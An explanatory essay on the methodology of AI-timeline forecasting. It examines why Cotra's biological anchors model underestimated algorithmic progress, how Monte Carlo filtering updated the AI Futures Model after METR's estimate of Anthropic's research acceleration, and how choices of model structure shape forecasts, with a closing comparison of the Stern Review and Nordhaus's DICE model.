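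Hardware prices explain little of the first row. A price that halves every 2.5 years gives 1.32 times as much computation per dollar each year, while *Slowdown After 2028* puts the current improvement at 1.4 times. That is about 5% of the total shortfall. The other 19% comes from spending and from longer training runs. Alexander says the spending assumption was fairly close but the model left out run length.

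The algorithmic estimate had a weak basis. Cotra relied mainly on a study of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or a 1.7x gain in efficiency each year. She then assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad task that nobody can yet train for. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error in this input, and the ImageNet data accounts for the rest. Alexander explains that later research found much faster algorithmic progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that matching an eight-year-old image classifier had become an easy task.

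The effect on the date is easiest to see if growth has no limits. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor was 11.5 orders of magnitude higher.

| Rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Years from GPT-3 to the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6x | 20.6 |
| Observed computation, assumed algorithms | 4.7x | 17.1 |
| Assumed computation, observed algorithms | 8.3x | 12.5 |
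| Both as observed | 10.8x | 11.1 |

Correcting both rates moves the date 9.5 years earlier, from 2041 to 2031. The algorithmic rate accounts for 7.1 of those years, averaged over the two orders in which the rates could be corrected. Correcting it alone would have brought the forecast within a year and a half of the fully corrected one.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. That is 22 years earlier than Cotra's median of 2052, and much of the gap beyond 9.5 years probably comes from the slow growth she expected after 2040. With the observed rates, the gap closes before spending reaches its limit.

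At 3x a year, algorithms would reach her limit of a 1,000-fold improvement much sooner, in a little over six years, by late 2026. If they then stopped improving while computation kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the medium-horizon date would be late 2035 instead of 2031. A forecaster who corrects the rate should therefore also reconsider the limit.

All of these shares depend on the 3.0x figure. Algorithmic progress is difficult to measure, and estimates vary tenfold depending on the task, so "about three-quarters" is a better summary than 76%.

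### Would a sensitivity analysis have found the problem?

Cotra explored the sensitivity of her forecast by publishing conservative and aggressive versions alongside her best guess. Grilo and Holm report in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022) that she considered medians from 2040 to 2090 plausible, and thought probabilities from 2% to 45% could be defensible for arrival by 2036. Neither range makes arrival by 2030 look likely.

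A more formal analysis could easily have missed the problem too. The ranges below were available in 2020, and the dates come from the same simplified calculation as before. The range of 13 to 36 months comes from a colleague's summary of an older study of algorithmic progress in six fields, which Cotra also used.

| Input | Range | Date when affordable | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | Short to long anchor | 2035 to 2062 | 27 years |
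| Algorithmic halving time, improvement limited to 1,000-fold | 13 to 36 months | 2043 to 2046 | 3 years |
| Algorithmic halving time, no limit on improvement | 13 to 36 months | 2036 to 2046 | 10 years |

With the limit in place, shortening the halving time from two years to 13 months has no effect on the medium-horizon date. Algorithmic progress reaches the 1,000-fold limit sooner, but the date then depends on growth in computation. A one-at-a-time analysis would therefore have ranked the halving time far below the horizon, unless the analyst also raised the limit. A limit that slows progress gradually would hide less of the effect. A global analysis would have found this strong interaction between the halving time and the limit if it had varied both.

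Even then, the range of 13 to 36 months would have been too narrow, because growth of 3.0x a year is a halving every 7.6 months. Cotra would have learned from a global analysis that algorithms needed more careful study, but the analysis would not have put much probability on the rate that occurred.

Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the halving time of hardware prices and for algorithmic progress. Alexander agrees and suggests that a formal analysis using distributions for these inputs might have shown that they were crucial. That is plausible, though only if someone had also questioned the limit and the data.

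Cotra's own warnings were a mixed guide to her model's errors. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components. Hadshar also quotes her as saying that her hardware price forecasts were the "most likely to be knowably mistaken", but those have held up well so far. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation. He added, almost in passing, that she had spent her time on the wrong things, citing the single study behind the algorithmic forecast, and this turned out to be the better criticism.

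Alexander also says that the choice among horizon anchors hardly matters compared with algorithmic progress. That is true at the observed growth rates but not at the ones Cotra assumed. At the observed rate of 10.8-fold a year, effective compute grows by the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long anchors in less than seven years, compared with 27 years in the simplified version of her model. Cotra called the choice of anchor her biggest uncertainty, but it lost most of its influence because the growth rate she assumed was too low.

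### Can the model be tuned to any answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, distrusted both the anchors and the method. In a later reply to the commenter who had reached 2030, he asked why a forecaster who can get 2030 or 2050 equally well from "biological anchoring" does not admit to starting with an intuition and choosing parameters to fit it. The commenter replied that he thought working with the model had changed his own intuitions. But he conceded that people generally fit models to what they already believe, and said that intuition still plays a central part in his forecasts.

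The published results support Yudkowsky on the range of answers. With the same structure and inputs chosen by reasonable people, the model has produced medians from about 2030 to the last third of the century, so its median alone is weak evidence about the date. A forecaster who wanted a particular year could get it by adjusting weights that observations are unlikely to settle soon.

But forecasters can't choose every input that freely. To get about 2030 from the medium-horizon anchor, a forecaster has to claim roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute. Other people can check that claim within a few years, but they can't check a 30% weight on one anchor the same way. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the weights than to the trend rates, where the largest known error occurred.

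Yudkowsky also expected an earlier date because he thought that if the current approach to AI would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one before then. Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was basically right about the timing, although the rapid progress so far has come from the existing approach.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms but defended the model on different grounds. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he says the model estimates the cost of a crude method of trial and error, which at the time would have cost around a million trillion dollars for tasks lasting days to months. He did not expect anyone to build transformative AI that way. The model also leaves out obstacles such as the difficulty of finding suitable training data.

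He replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model is useful for ruling out extreme views. He gave his own probabilities and the range outside which he would struggle to understand someone's reasoning.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
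| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The lower ends of these ranges have held up better than the upper ends. With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's version of the model gives a median of 2030, which implies a probability of more than 50% by 2036. The upper end for 2036 relied on the same trend rates as the forecast it was meant to hedge.

The model estimates when a brute-force method of building transformative AI would become affordable. If that method would work, this date is roughly the latest that transformative AI should become possible, since a cheaper method or faster growth can only bring it forward. The model therefore gives Karnofsky a reason to doubt very low probabilities for 2060 or 2100, as long as training data and other obstacles do not delay progress for decades. It gives him much less reason to doubt high probabilities for 2036.

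## Testing a model's inputs against new observations

A forecaster who has sampled all the inputs together can reuse those model runs when new evidence arrives. Monte Carlo filtering compares every run with an observation and keeps the runs that match. The inputs of the kept runs show which values are more consistent with the observation, and their outputs give a revised forecast. Robert Spear and George Hornberger developed the method around 1980 in a study of algae in an Australian estuary.

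To find out which inputs an observation bears on, the forecaster calculates for each one

dᵢ = max over x of |F_kept(x) − F_rejected(x)|

where F(x) is the share of runs in which the input is no higher than x. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A large gap means that the observation favours some values of the input over others.

As a small example, suppose the uplift formula is run with a present uplift of 1.5x, 2x or 3x, a doubling time for (uplift − 1) of 3, 4, 6 or 12 months, and a target of 20x or 32x. This gives 24 runs, which we assume are equally likely. The table shows the predicted uplift after a year for each run, which does not depend on the target.

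| Present uplift | Doubling in 3 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 9x | 5x | 3x | 2x |
| 2x | 17x | 9x | 5x | 3x |
| 3x | 33x | 17x | 9x | 5x |

A year later, a study finds an uplift between 7x and 12x. Only the three combinations that give 9x fall in that range, so six of the 24 runs remain. None of the six has a doubling time of 12 months, compared with a third of the rejected runs, so the gap for the doubling time is 0.33. The gap for the target is zero because the observation provides no information about it.

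The gap for present uplift is also zero, but this is misleading. All three starting values survive equally often, but each survives with only one doubling time, so anyone who learned the starting value would also know the trend rate. Comparing inputs one at a time misses this link, so it helps to plot pairs of inputs for the surviving runs as well.

Before the study, arrival in the 24 runs ranged from 10 to 71 months after the starting date. In the six runs that the study did not rule out, it ranges from 16 to 24 months. The study could not provide evidence about the target, which now accounts for two to four months of that range.

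A filter with a lower limit of 7x keeps a run that predicts 7x and discards one that predicts 6.9x. Another method is to keep every run and weight it by how probable the observation would be if that run were true. This applies Bayes' rule to a sample of runs, and it matters most when the observation is uncertain.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

The AI Futures Project used such a filter in November 2026, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, where they studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staff, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure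 were 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave a ratio of 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

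The 1.9x is a ratio of two slopes, so an unusually slow start would inflate it. METR lists this as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. Another is the index's focus on tasks whose results are easy to check. METR might also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

Readers cannot check most of the evidence because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly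 how much AI was speeding up research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team also disagreed among themselves.

Anthropic had reached a similar figure on its own. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version of its August risk report put the acceleration just below 2x, and that the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that report. The agreement makes a simple error by METR less likely, but both estimates rely on Anthropic's data and would share any flaw in it.

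### From 2x to 1.7x

The AI Futures Model predicts how much AI speeds up progress, not Anthropic's overall rate of progress, so the forecasters first had to separate AI's contribution from other causes. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues inferred an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x from the two figures.

There are two natural ways to take 80% of a doubling. Since growth factors multiply, a forecaster can take 80% of the logarithm:

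2^0.8 = 1.74

Alternatively, taking 80% of the added speed gives 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. The published 1.7x fits the first calculation better. The result depends heavily on the two inputs, but hardly at all on the choice of calculation at 2x.

| Overall acceleration | Basis | AI-driven part if AI's share is 60% | AI-driven part if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.17x | 1.23x |
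| 1.4x | Index with all developers' models | 1.22x | 1.31x |
| 1.7x | Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its newest models | 1.37x | 1.53x |
| 2x | METR's central estimate | 1.52x | 1.74x |
| 3x | High figure that would not surprise METR | 1.93x | 2.41x |

The third row comes from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. The 1.7x in that system card refers to overall progress, so its match with the AI Futures Project's 1.7x is a coincidence.

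For AI to speed up overall research progress by 1.7x, it has to give each employee an uplift of much more than 1.7x, because research also needs computing power. In a model by Greenblatt, researchers have to work about seven times as fast for overall progress to speed up by 1.6x.

### What the filter returned

In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution had given a less than 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. Lifland and colleagues did not change the model or its input distributions, but selected the runs that matched the new figure. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers, was February 2027. Kokotajlo's unfiltered forecast had reached 50% only around the end of 2028.

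They then added a second condition, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, which made the date later. With two observations, a run has to match how fast the speed-up has been rising as well as its level. If the part of the speed that AI adds went from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubled every 3.3 months. If the May figure had been 1.1x, it would have doubled every 2.1 months. As an illustration, if both trends continued as plain exponentials, the speed-up would reach 5x eight months after November in the first case and five months after in the second. Most runs that matched only the November figure had apparently been rising at roughly the faster rate, which would explain the later date.

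The forecasters set these results beside several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI's research judgement, extended at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Software research uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
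| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The extrapolations of research judgement, automation levels and labour uplift do not account for AI speeding up progress further, which partly explains why the filtered model is faster. The two dates in the third row again show how much the forecast depends on assumptions about the recent past. The December date is based on the assumption that staff report their own uplift accurately. The July date is based on the assumption that AI did no meaningful automation twelve months ago, so the whole speed-up has happened since and the increase is steeper.

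The forecasters also cite a toy model by Tom Davidson. It predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep accelerating progress. That condition is one of the main points in dispute, so the model's date adds little support to the other dates.

Their own forecasts use all of these methods. Each forecaster now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

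### Few runs, and from the tails

Of 1,000 runs from Kokotajlo's August distribution, fewer than 40 would reach 1.7x by November. With 40 survivors and 960 rejected runs, the gap dᵢ must exceed about 0.22 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the filter would detect only the strongest effects. The median of 40 runs is also imprecise, since it could easily fall at the 42nd or 58th percentile of the true distribution. Increasing the number of runs to about 25,000 would solve this problem by leaving up to 1,000 survivors.

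More runs do not help with the tails. To reach a speed-up that the model considers very unlikely, a run needs extreme values for some of its inputs, and the forecaster probably thought least about those parts of the distributions. Suppose two independent, normally distributed inputs add up to an output, and the observed output is higher than expected by an amount s. On average, the matching runs attribute to the first input

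s × σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

If the first input's range is twice as wide as the second's, the filter assigns 80% of the surprise to the first input and 20% to the second. If the ranges are equal, it assigns half to each. The observation can't be used to determine which split is right, but the forecast can depend on the split. In the small example, a fast trend from a low start and a slow trend from a high start both gave 9x but led to dates almost four months apart.

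In the median case among the surviving runs of the AI Futures Model, AI systems in September 2026 already matched a median researcher's judgement about which experiments to run. Other evidence can test this. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Assistance can still be very useful, and good judgement may not show up as autonomous work at first, but some of the surviving runs may match 1.7x for the wrong reason. Removing the runs with the best research judgement would probably move the date later, since Lifland and colleagues name that high starting level as one reason the filtered model is faster than the simple extrapolation.

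Treating 1.7x as a firm observation also ignores the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the August distribution was lognormal, with a median of 1.2x and a 4% probability of values above 1.7x. Suppose also that the AI-driven range from 1.23x to 2.41x is an 80% interval around METR's estimate. Combining the two by Bayes' rule gives a speed-up of just under 1.4x. A forecaster who trusted the August model would move only about a third of the way from 1.2x to 1.7x on a logarithmic scale.

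The forecasters can fairly answer that the August model no longer deserves that trust. They call its failure a modelling mistake and look for the cause. But the February date comes from the same model. If the model was badly wrong about the present, it may also be wrong about how a 1.7x speed-up grows into a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the filter cannot correct that. This is a good reason to give the simpler extrapolations more weight than the filtered median, as the forecasters appear to have done.

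### Why the model missed

Lifland and colleagues considered both different input values and changes to the model, but they describe this work as highly preliminary and came to no strong conclusion. Their first leading candidate concerns coding just before Automated Coder. It would fit their finding that each additional point on the capabilities index must recently have been raising software research uplift by a larger factor than before. A model fitted to the earlier, weaker relationship would underestimate the present speed-up even if it forecast capabilities correctly.

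Other forecasters missed it too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR itself had considered a marked acceleration unlikely, because research runs into diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power.

thezvi was much less surprised, since six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. He thinks people who changed their forecasts sharply in November should have done so earlier, and in a later post he doubted that forecasts should be so sensitive to the exact points on one company's graph. thezvi puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

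### Other causes of the acceleration

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's progress sped up but doubts that AI caused most of the speedup. METR, whose findings he had largely endorsed in an earlier explainer, ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training but not in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments very likely did grow faster, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it.

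In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 1.24x. On a logarithmic scale, that is 31% of a twofold acceleration, more than the 20% that METR guesses came from all causes other than AI. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, one could credit AI with both the computing power and the faster researchers. The distinction matters for the forecast because a company can increase its experimental computing power faster than trend only while it can pay for it, whereas the AI Futures Model assumes that better AI feeds back into faster research.

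Tadepalli also finds the necessary labour uplift hard to believe. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of them than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, this implies that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

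That survey probably understates the total effect because it leaves out GPT-5.2's existing contribution, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly higher. It also covers a company other than Anthropic. Still, people are less likely to answer carelessly when asked about a hypothetical trade than when asked for a multiple, and the result is lower than the 1.2x that the AI Futures Project used for May. If the true speed-up at Anthropic were as small as the survey result, the forecasters would have had little reason to move their dates earlier.

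His other main objection concerns the forecast of when AI will beat top experts at virtually everything. Many people with later forecasts expect a long delay between automating AI research and reaching that milestone, for instance because data are hard to collect in other fields. METR measured only the speed of AI research, so its estimate has no bearing on the length of that delay, just as the study in the small example had no bearing on the target uplift. Filtering can bring the later milestone forward by making research automation arrive sooner, but it doesn't change the forecasters' August assumptions about the remaining distance.

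He also gives some weight to the fact that Google DeepMind's public models have recently returned to being among the best. DeepMind's published results on research automation are closer to OpenAI's than to what METR reported about Anthropic. If a large internal speed-up determined which company had the best models, DeepMind should have struggled to catch up. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Anthropic and OpenAI may still be well ahead with unreleased models.

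### Slower growth on everyday research tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam challenges the benchmarks behind all of these estimates. In September 2026, OpenAI published data on how often its AI systems succeeded at its researchers' actual tasks, grouped by task length. Google published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI extended its series in November. From these data, Naam estimates an 80% time horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

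Horizons inferred from the capabilities index are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR had expected some gap, perhaps up to tenfold, because it times skilled people who are new to the task, and a company's own experts work faster. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months. That lag would stay constant if both kept growing at the same rate.

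The more important part of Naam's argument is about the growth rate. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implies, which would make the lag longer every month. A forecaster who accepts this should lengthen the doubling time as well as lower the starting value.

Four months is a short window for estimating a trend, and the tasks themselves can change. Researchers who trust an AI system more will give it harder work, so its success rate at a given task length could stay flat while it improves. A fixed set of benchmark tasks avoids this problem but leaves out the messy work. METR also found signs that Anthropic's index had sometimes risen more slowly than the real-world effect of its models, the opposite of Naam's pattern. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has released less than OpenAI has,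 so the three companies may differ. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

METR's estimate and Naam's can both be right, since METR's covers well-specified tasks and Naam's covers whatever researchers happened to ask for. The AI Futures Project could add slow growth on everyday tasks as a third condition in its filter. If hardly any runs met all three conditions, the model could not explain both sets of data with plausible inputs, at least while it treats the leading companies as one.

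The filtered model can also be tested soon. Half of the runs that matched the 1.7x speed-up have a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. If none exists by then, the forecasters will have to discard those runs, and the old 75th-percentile date will become the new median. A less drastic test is to track the speed-up itself. If the part that AI adds keeps doubling every 3.3 months, the total will be about 2.3x in February and 3.5x in May.

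## Choices that no input represents

Filtering discards the runs of a model that disagree with the evidence, but every run comes from the same function f, and many of the choices behind that function have no corresponding input. These structural choices determine which quantity the forecaster extrapolates, which causes of progress the model leaves out, how the inputs combine, and what the forecast is conditional on. An analyst can vary every input across its whole range without learning what a differently built model would have forecast.

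The law of total variance shows how much this can hide. If M is the form of the model and Y its output,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

The first term is the average variance within a model, and the second is the variance between models. Suppose two defensible models give average dates five years apart, each with a standard deviation of two years, and the forecaster considers them equally likely to be right. The variance within each model is 2² = 4, and the variance between them is 2.5² = 6.25. The choice of model accounts for 61% of the total variance, but Sobol indices calculated from either model alone would leave it out.

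Forecasts based on the human brain can depend heavily on which quantity they use. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each compared computing power with the number of operations a brain performs per second. Both expected human-level AI in the late 2020s. Cotra also started from the brain but estimated the computation needed for training, which gave a median of about 2050. The older calculation has no term for training, so varying its inputs could not have revealed the disagreement. The AI Futures Project thinks the older forecasts have held up surprisingly well.

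Leaving out a cause can bias a forecast in either direction. Simply extending METR's time-horizon trend omits possible shortages of chips, energy and investment, which would slow progress, and AI's own contribution to research, which would speed it up. Extending the trend is also a choice. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. METR's series began with models from 2019, so in December 2025 the rule supported extrapolation until about 2032. The model nevertheless runs into the 2050s and beyond, and its forecasters accept that reality is more likely to diverge from the model the further it runs.

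### What changed in December 2025

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast moved three to five years later, mostly because it treated the automation of AI research differently. With Lifland's median inputs, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the *AI 2027* model to December 2031. The forecasters divided these five years roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay | What changed |
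|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years | Form of the model |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year | Form of the model |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year | Inputs |
| New values for other inputs, mostly about time horizon | 1 year | Inputs |

Changes to the form of the model account for about three of the five years, although part of the first row comes from the interpolation bug that titotal found. Time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected, which accounts for 0.6 years. The new model gives a 9% probability that the superhuman coder will arrive before the old model's median.

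The first row is partly due to an assumption that the forecasters had not noticed they were making. In the *AI 2027* model, if AI made research twice as fast from now on, software would improve twice as fast forever, which can only be true if improvements never get harder to find.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose software efficiency doubles every eight months, the target is ten doublings away, and AI permanently doubles the effective research effort today. If improvements never get harder to find, the wait falls from 80 months to 40. Now suppose that they do, so that effort must double every 16 months merely to keep efficiency doubling every eight. This is Kwa's equation for software progress with β = 0.5, simplified so that progress depends only on effort and current efficiency. The wait t then solves

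2 × 2^(t/16) − 1 = √1,024

which gives t = 16 × log₂(16.5) ≈ 65 months. AI's help saves 15 months instead of 40. However distant the target, it can never save more than 16, because effort would have doubled within 16 months anyway.

The old model effectively set β to 0, but β was not in its list of inputs, so nobody could vary it. A forecaster can often turn a structural choice into an input, as happened with β, but has to notice the choice first, which is the hard part.

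The form of a model also affects how its outputs are correlated. In the December model, runs in which coding automation arrives early tend to reach superintelligence quickly afterwards, partly because the forecasters specified correlations between the inputs for coding and for research judgement. Kokotajlo doubts this link. He suspects that progress could be extremely fast if automation arrives late, because companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then.

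### Adjustments made outside the model

A forecaster who knows that a model leaves something out can correct its output by hand. Lifland did this when he moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, a much larger shift. Part of his correction concerns training data, because the model in effect assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms.

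He adjusted in the opposite direction for the period after Automated Coder, raising the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of that milestone from the model's 43% to 60%. The model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which he thought could matter within that time. It also leaves out the possibility that companies with abundant AI labour will switch to research that needs less computing power.

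Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution. He gave more weight to earlier dates because of his intuition and some private information, and to later dates out of caution. He ended with a 9% probability that AI progress would go "crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% probability that artificial general intelligence would still not exist in 2050. Critics can dispute each of Lifland's reasons, but outsiders can't assess Kokotajlo's private information.

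Lifland's similar caution about the *AI 2027* model had seemed right to him, but later events were evidence against this correction. By November 2026 he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone that comes after Automated Coder, in 2027. On that view, the December model's date of late 2030 for Automated Coder was already too late, and his correction made the forecast worse by moving it later still. Forecasters should therefore publish the model's result beside the adjusted one, as Lifland did, so that readers can compare both with events.

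### What the forecast is conditional on

The August 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas their December 2025 forecasts had no such condition. Lifland's median moved from mid-2032 to January 2030, but part of that change may come from the added condition.

To turn a conditional forecast F(t) into an ordinary one, a forecaster needs a view about politics and company decisions, which the model does not contain. In the simplest case, there is a probability q that governments or companies slow development enough to delay arrival by s years:

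P(arrival by t) = (1 − q) × F(t) + q × F(t − s)

Kokotajlo's conditional forecast gave a 50% chance that Automated Coder would arrive by November 2027. If there is a 40% chance of a two-year delay, a figure chosen only for illustration, the case without a delay contributes 0.6 × 50% = 30%. The case with a delay contributes zero, because Automated Coder had not arrived by November 2025. The probability of arrival by November 2027 therefore falls to 30%, although nothing about the technology has changed.

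The condition also makes the forecast harder to test. If a government restricts training and 2028 passes without an Automated Coder, the forecasters can fairly say their condition was not met. To keep the forecast testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as a deliberate slowdown and how much delay they expect it to cause.

A published forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, but few models include this effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under researchers' direction, uses Moore's law as an example. It began as an observation about chips, but companies then planned around it because they expected to fall behind otherwise. A forecast of rapid AI progress could similarly attract investment, or prompt regulation that slows progress.

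### Varying the form of the model

Some structural choices can be tested like inputs. Saltelli's *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment* describes adding a "trigger" to the model, an input whose value selects the structure. Each run draws a value for the trigger along with the ordinary inputs, so the choice of structure gets its own sensitivity index. In the example with two models five years apart, the trigger's first-order index would be 61%. Saltelli also cites a study of whether to burn or dispose of urban waste, in which the uncertainty in the decision came from the choice of environmental index, not the quality of the data.

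Multiverse analysis extends this to every choice that an analyst could reasonably defend. The analyst lists the options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. One example is the time-horizon forecast of Automated Coder, starting from the horizons that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 (27 minutes at 80% success and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%). Combining the three trend windows, three targets and two curves from earlier sections with the two success rates gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 forecasts.

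| Choice | Options | Average wait for each option |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the data for the trend | 2019, 2023 or 2024 | 69, 46 or 31 months |
| Curve | Constant doubling time, or each doubling 8% shorter | 60 or 37 months |
| Target horizon | 1, 3 or 125 years of work | 40, 45 or 61 months |
| Success rate | 80% or 50% | 54 or 44 months |

The 36 dates run from June 2027 to early 2036, with a median in mid-2029, and 28 of them fall before the end of 2030. The choice of window affects the date most. The 78% share of dates before the end of 2030 is not a probability, because the combinations are not equally plausible and adding another window would change the count. Some combinations may not be defensible. For example, a forecaster who uses the fast trend since 2024 and also assumes each doubling is easier than the last may be counting the same recent acceleration twice.

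The economist Edward Leamer proposed a stricter test called extreme bounds analysis. In its usual form, the analyst estimates the effect of one variable in a regression using many different sets of control variables, and records only the lowest and highest estimates. If one is negative and the other positive, the analyst cannot determine even the direction of the effect from the data. Leamer calls a conclusion "sturdy" only if the set of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of results is narrow enough to be useful.

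Across the 36 forecasts, "Automated Coder arrives before 2040" is sturdy, but "before 2031" is not. A forecaster could make the second claim sturdy by keeping only the 80% success rate, the two later windows and the targets of one and three years. The dates would then run from October 2027 to October 2030. But this excludes the 125-year target that Lifland used in December 2025, so it is doubtful that the smaller set is wide enough to be credible. Conversely, a single far-fetched option can widen the bounds until no conclusion is sturdy, and the method gives that option as much influence as the most plausible one.

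All 36 forecasts also extrapolate time horizon and ignore AI's effect on research. Neither method can test a choice that the analyst did not think to list, such as the *AI 2027* forecasters' choice about diminishing returns. Other people's models are useful here because their builders will probably have made different choices without noticing.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the price of carbon

Climate economics has one of the clearest cases of rival models run on the same input. The Stern Review, led by the economist Nicholas Stern and published by the British government in 2006, called for immediate and deep cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions. It put the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more ton, at $311. The DICE model, built by William Nordhaus of Yale, gave a recommended carbon price of $17.12 a ton for 2005, rising gradually to $270 by 2100.

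Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, suspected that the gap came mainly from the pure rate of time preference, ρ, which is the yearly rate at which an economist reduces the weight on people's welfare simply because they live later. DICE's rate began at 3% a year, while the Stern Review used 0.1%. At a constant 3%, the welfare of people a century from now counts for 5% as much as ours, and at 0.1% it counts for 90% as much. When Nordhaus put 0.1% into DICE and changed nothing else, the recommended price rose from $17.12 to $159.

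That change alone closes 77% of the gap between the two prices on a logarithmic scale. With the same rate of time preference, the two models' prices still differ by a factor of two. Nordhaus could not trace the source of the remaining difference, partly because the Stern Review used a different and more complicated model. He also noted that results become extremely sensitive to other inputs when the discount rate is near zero.

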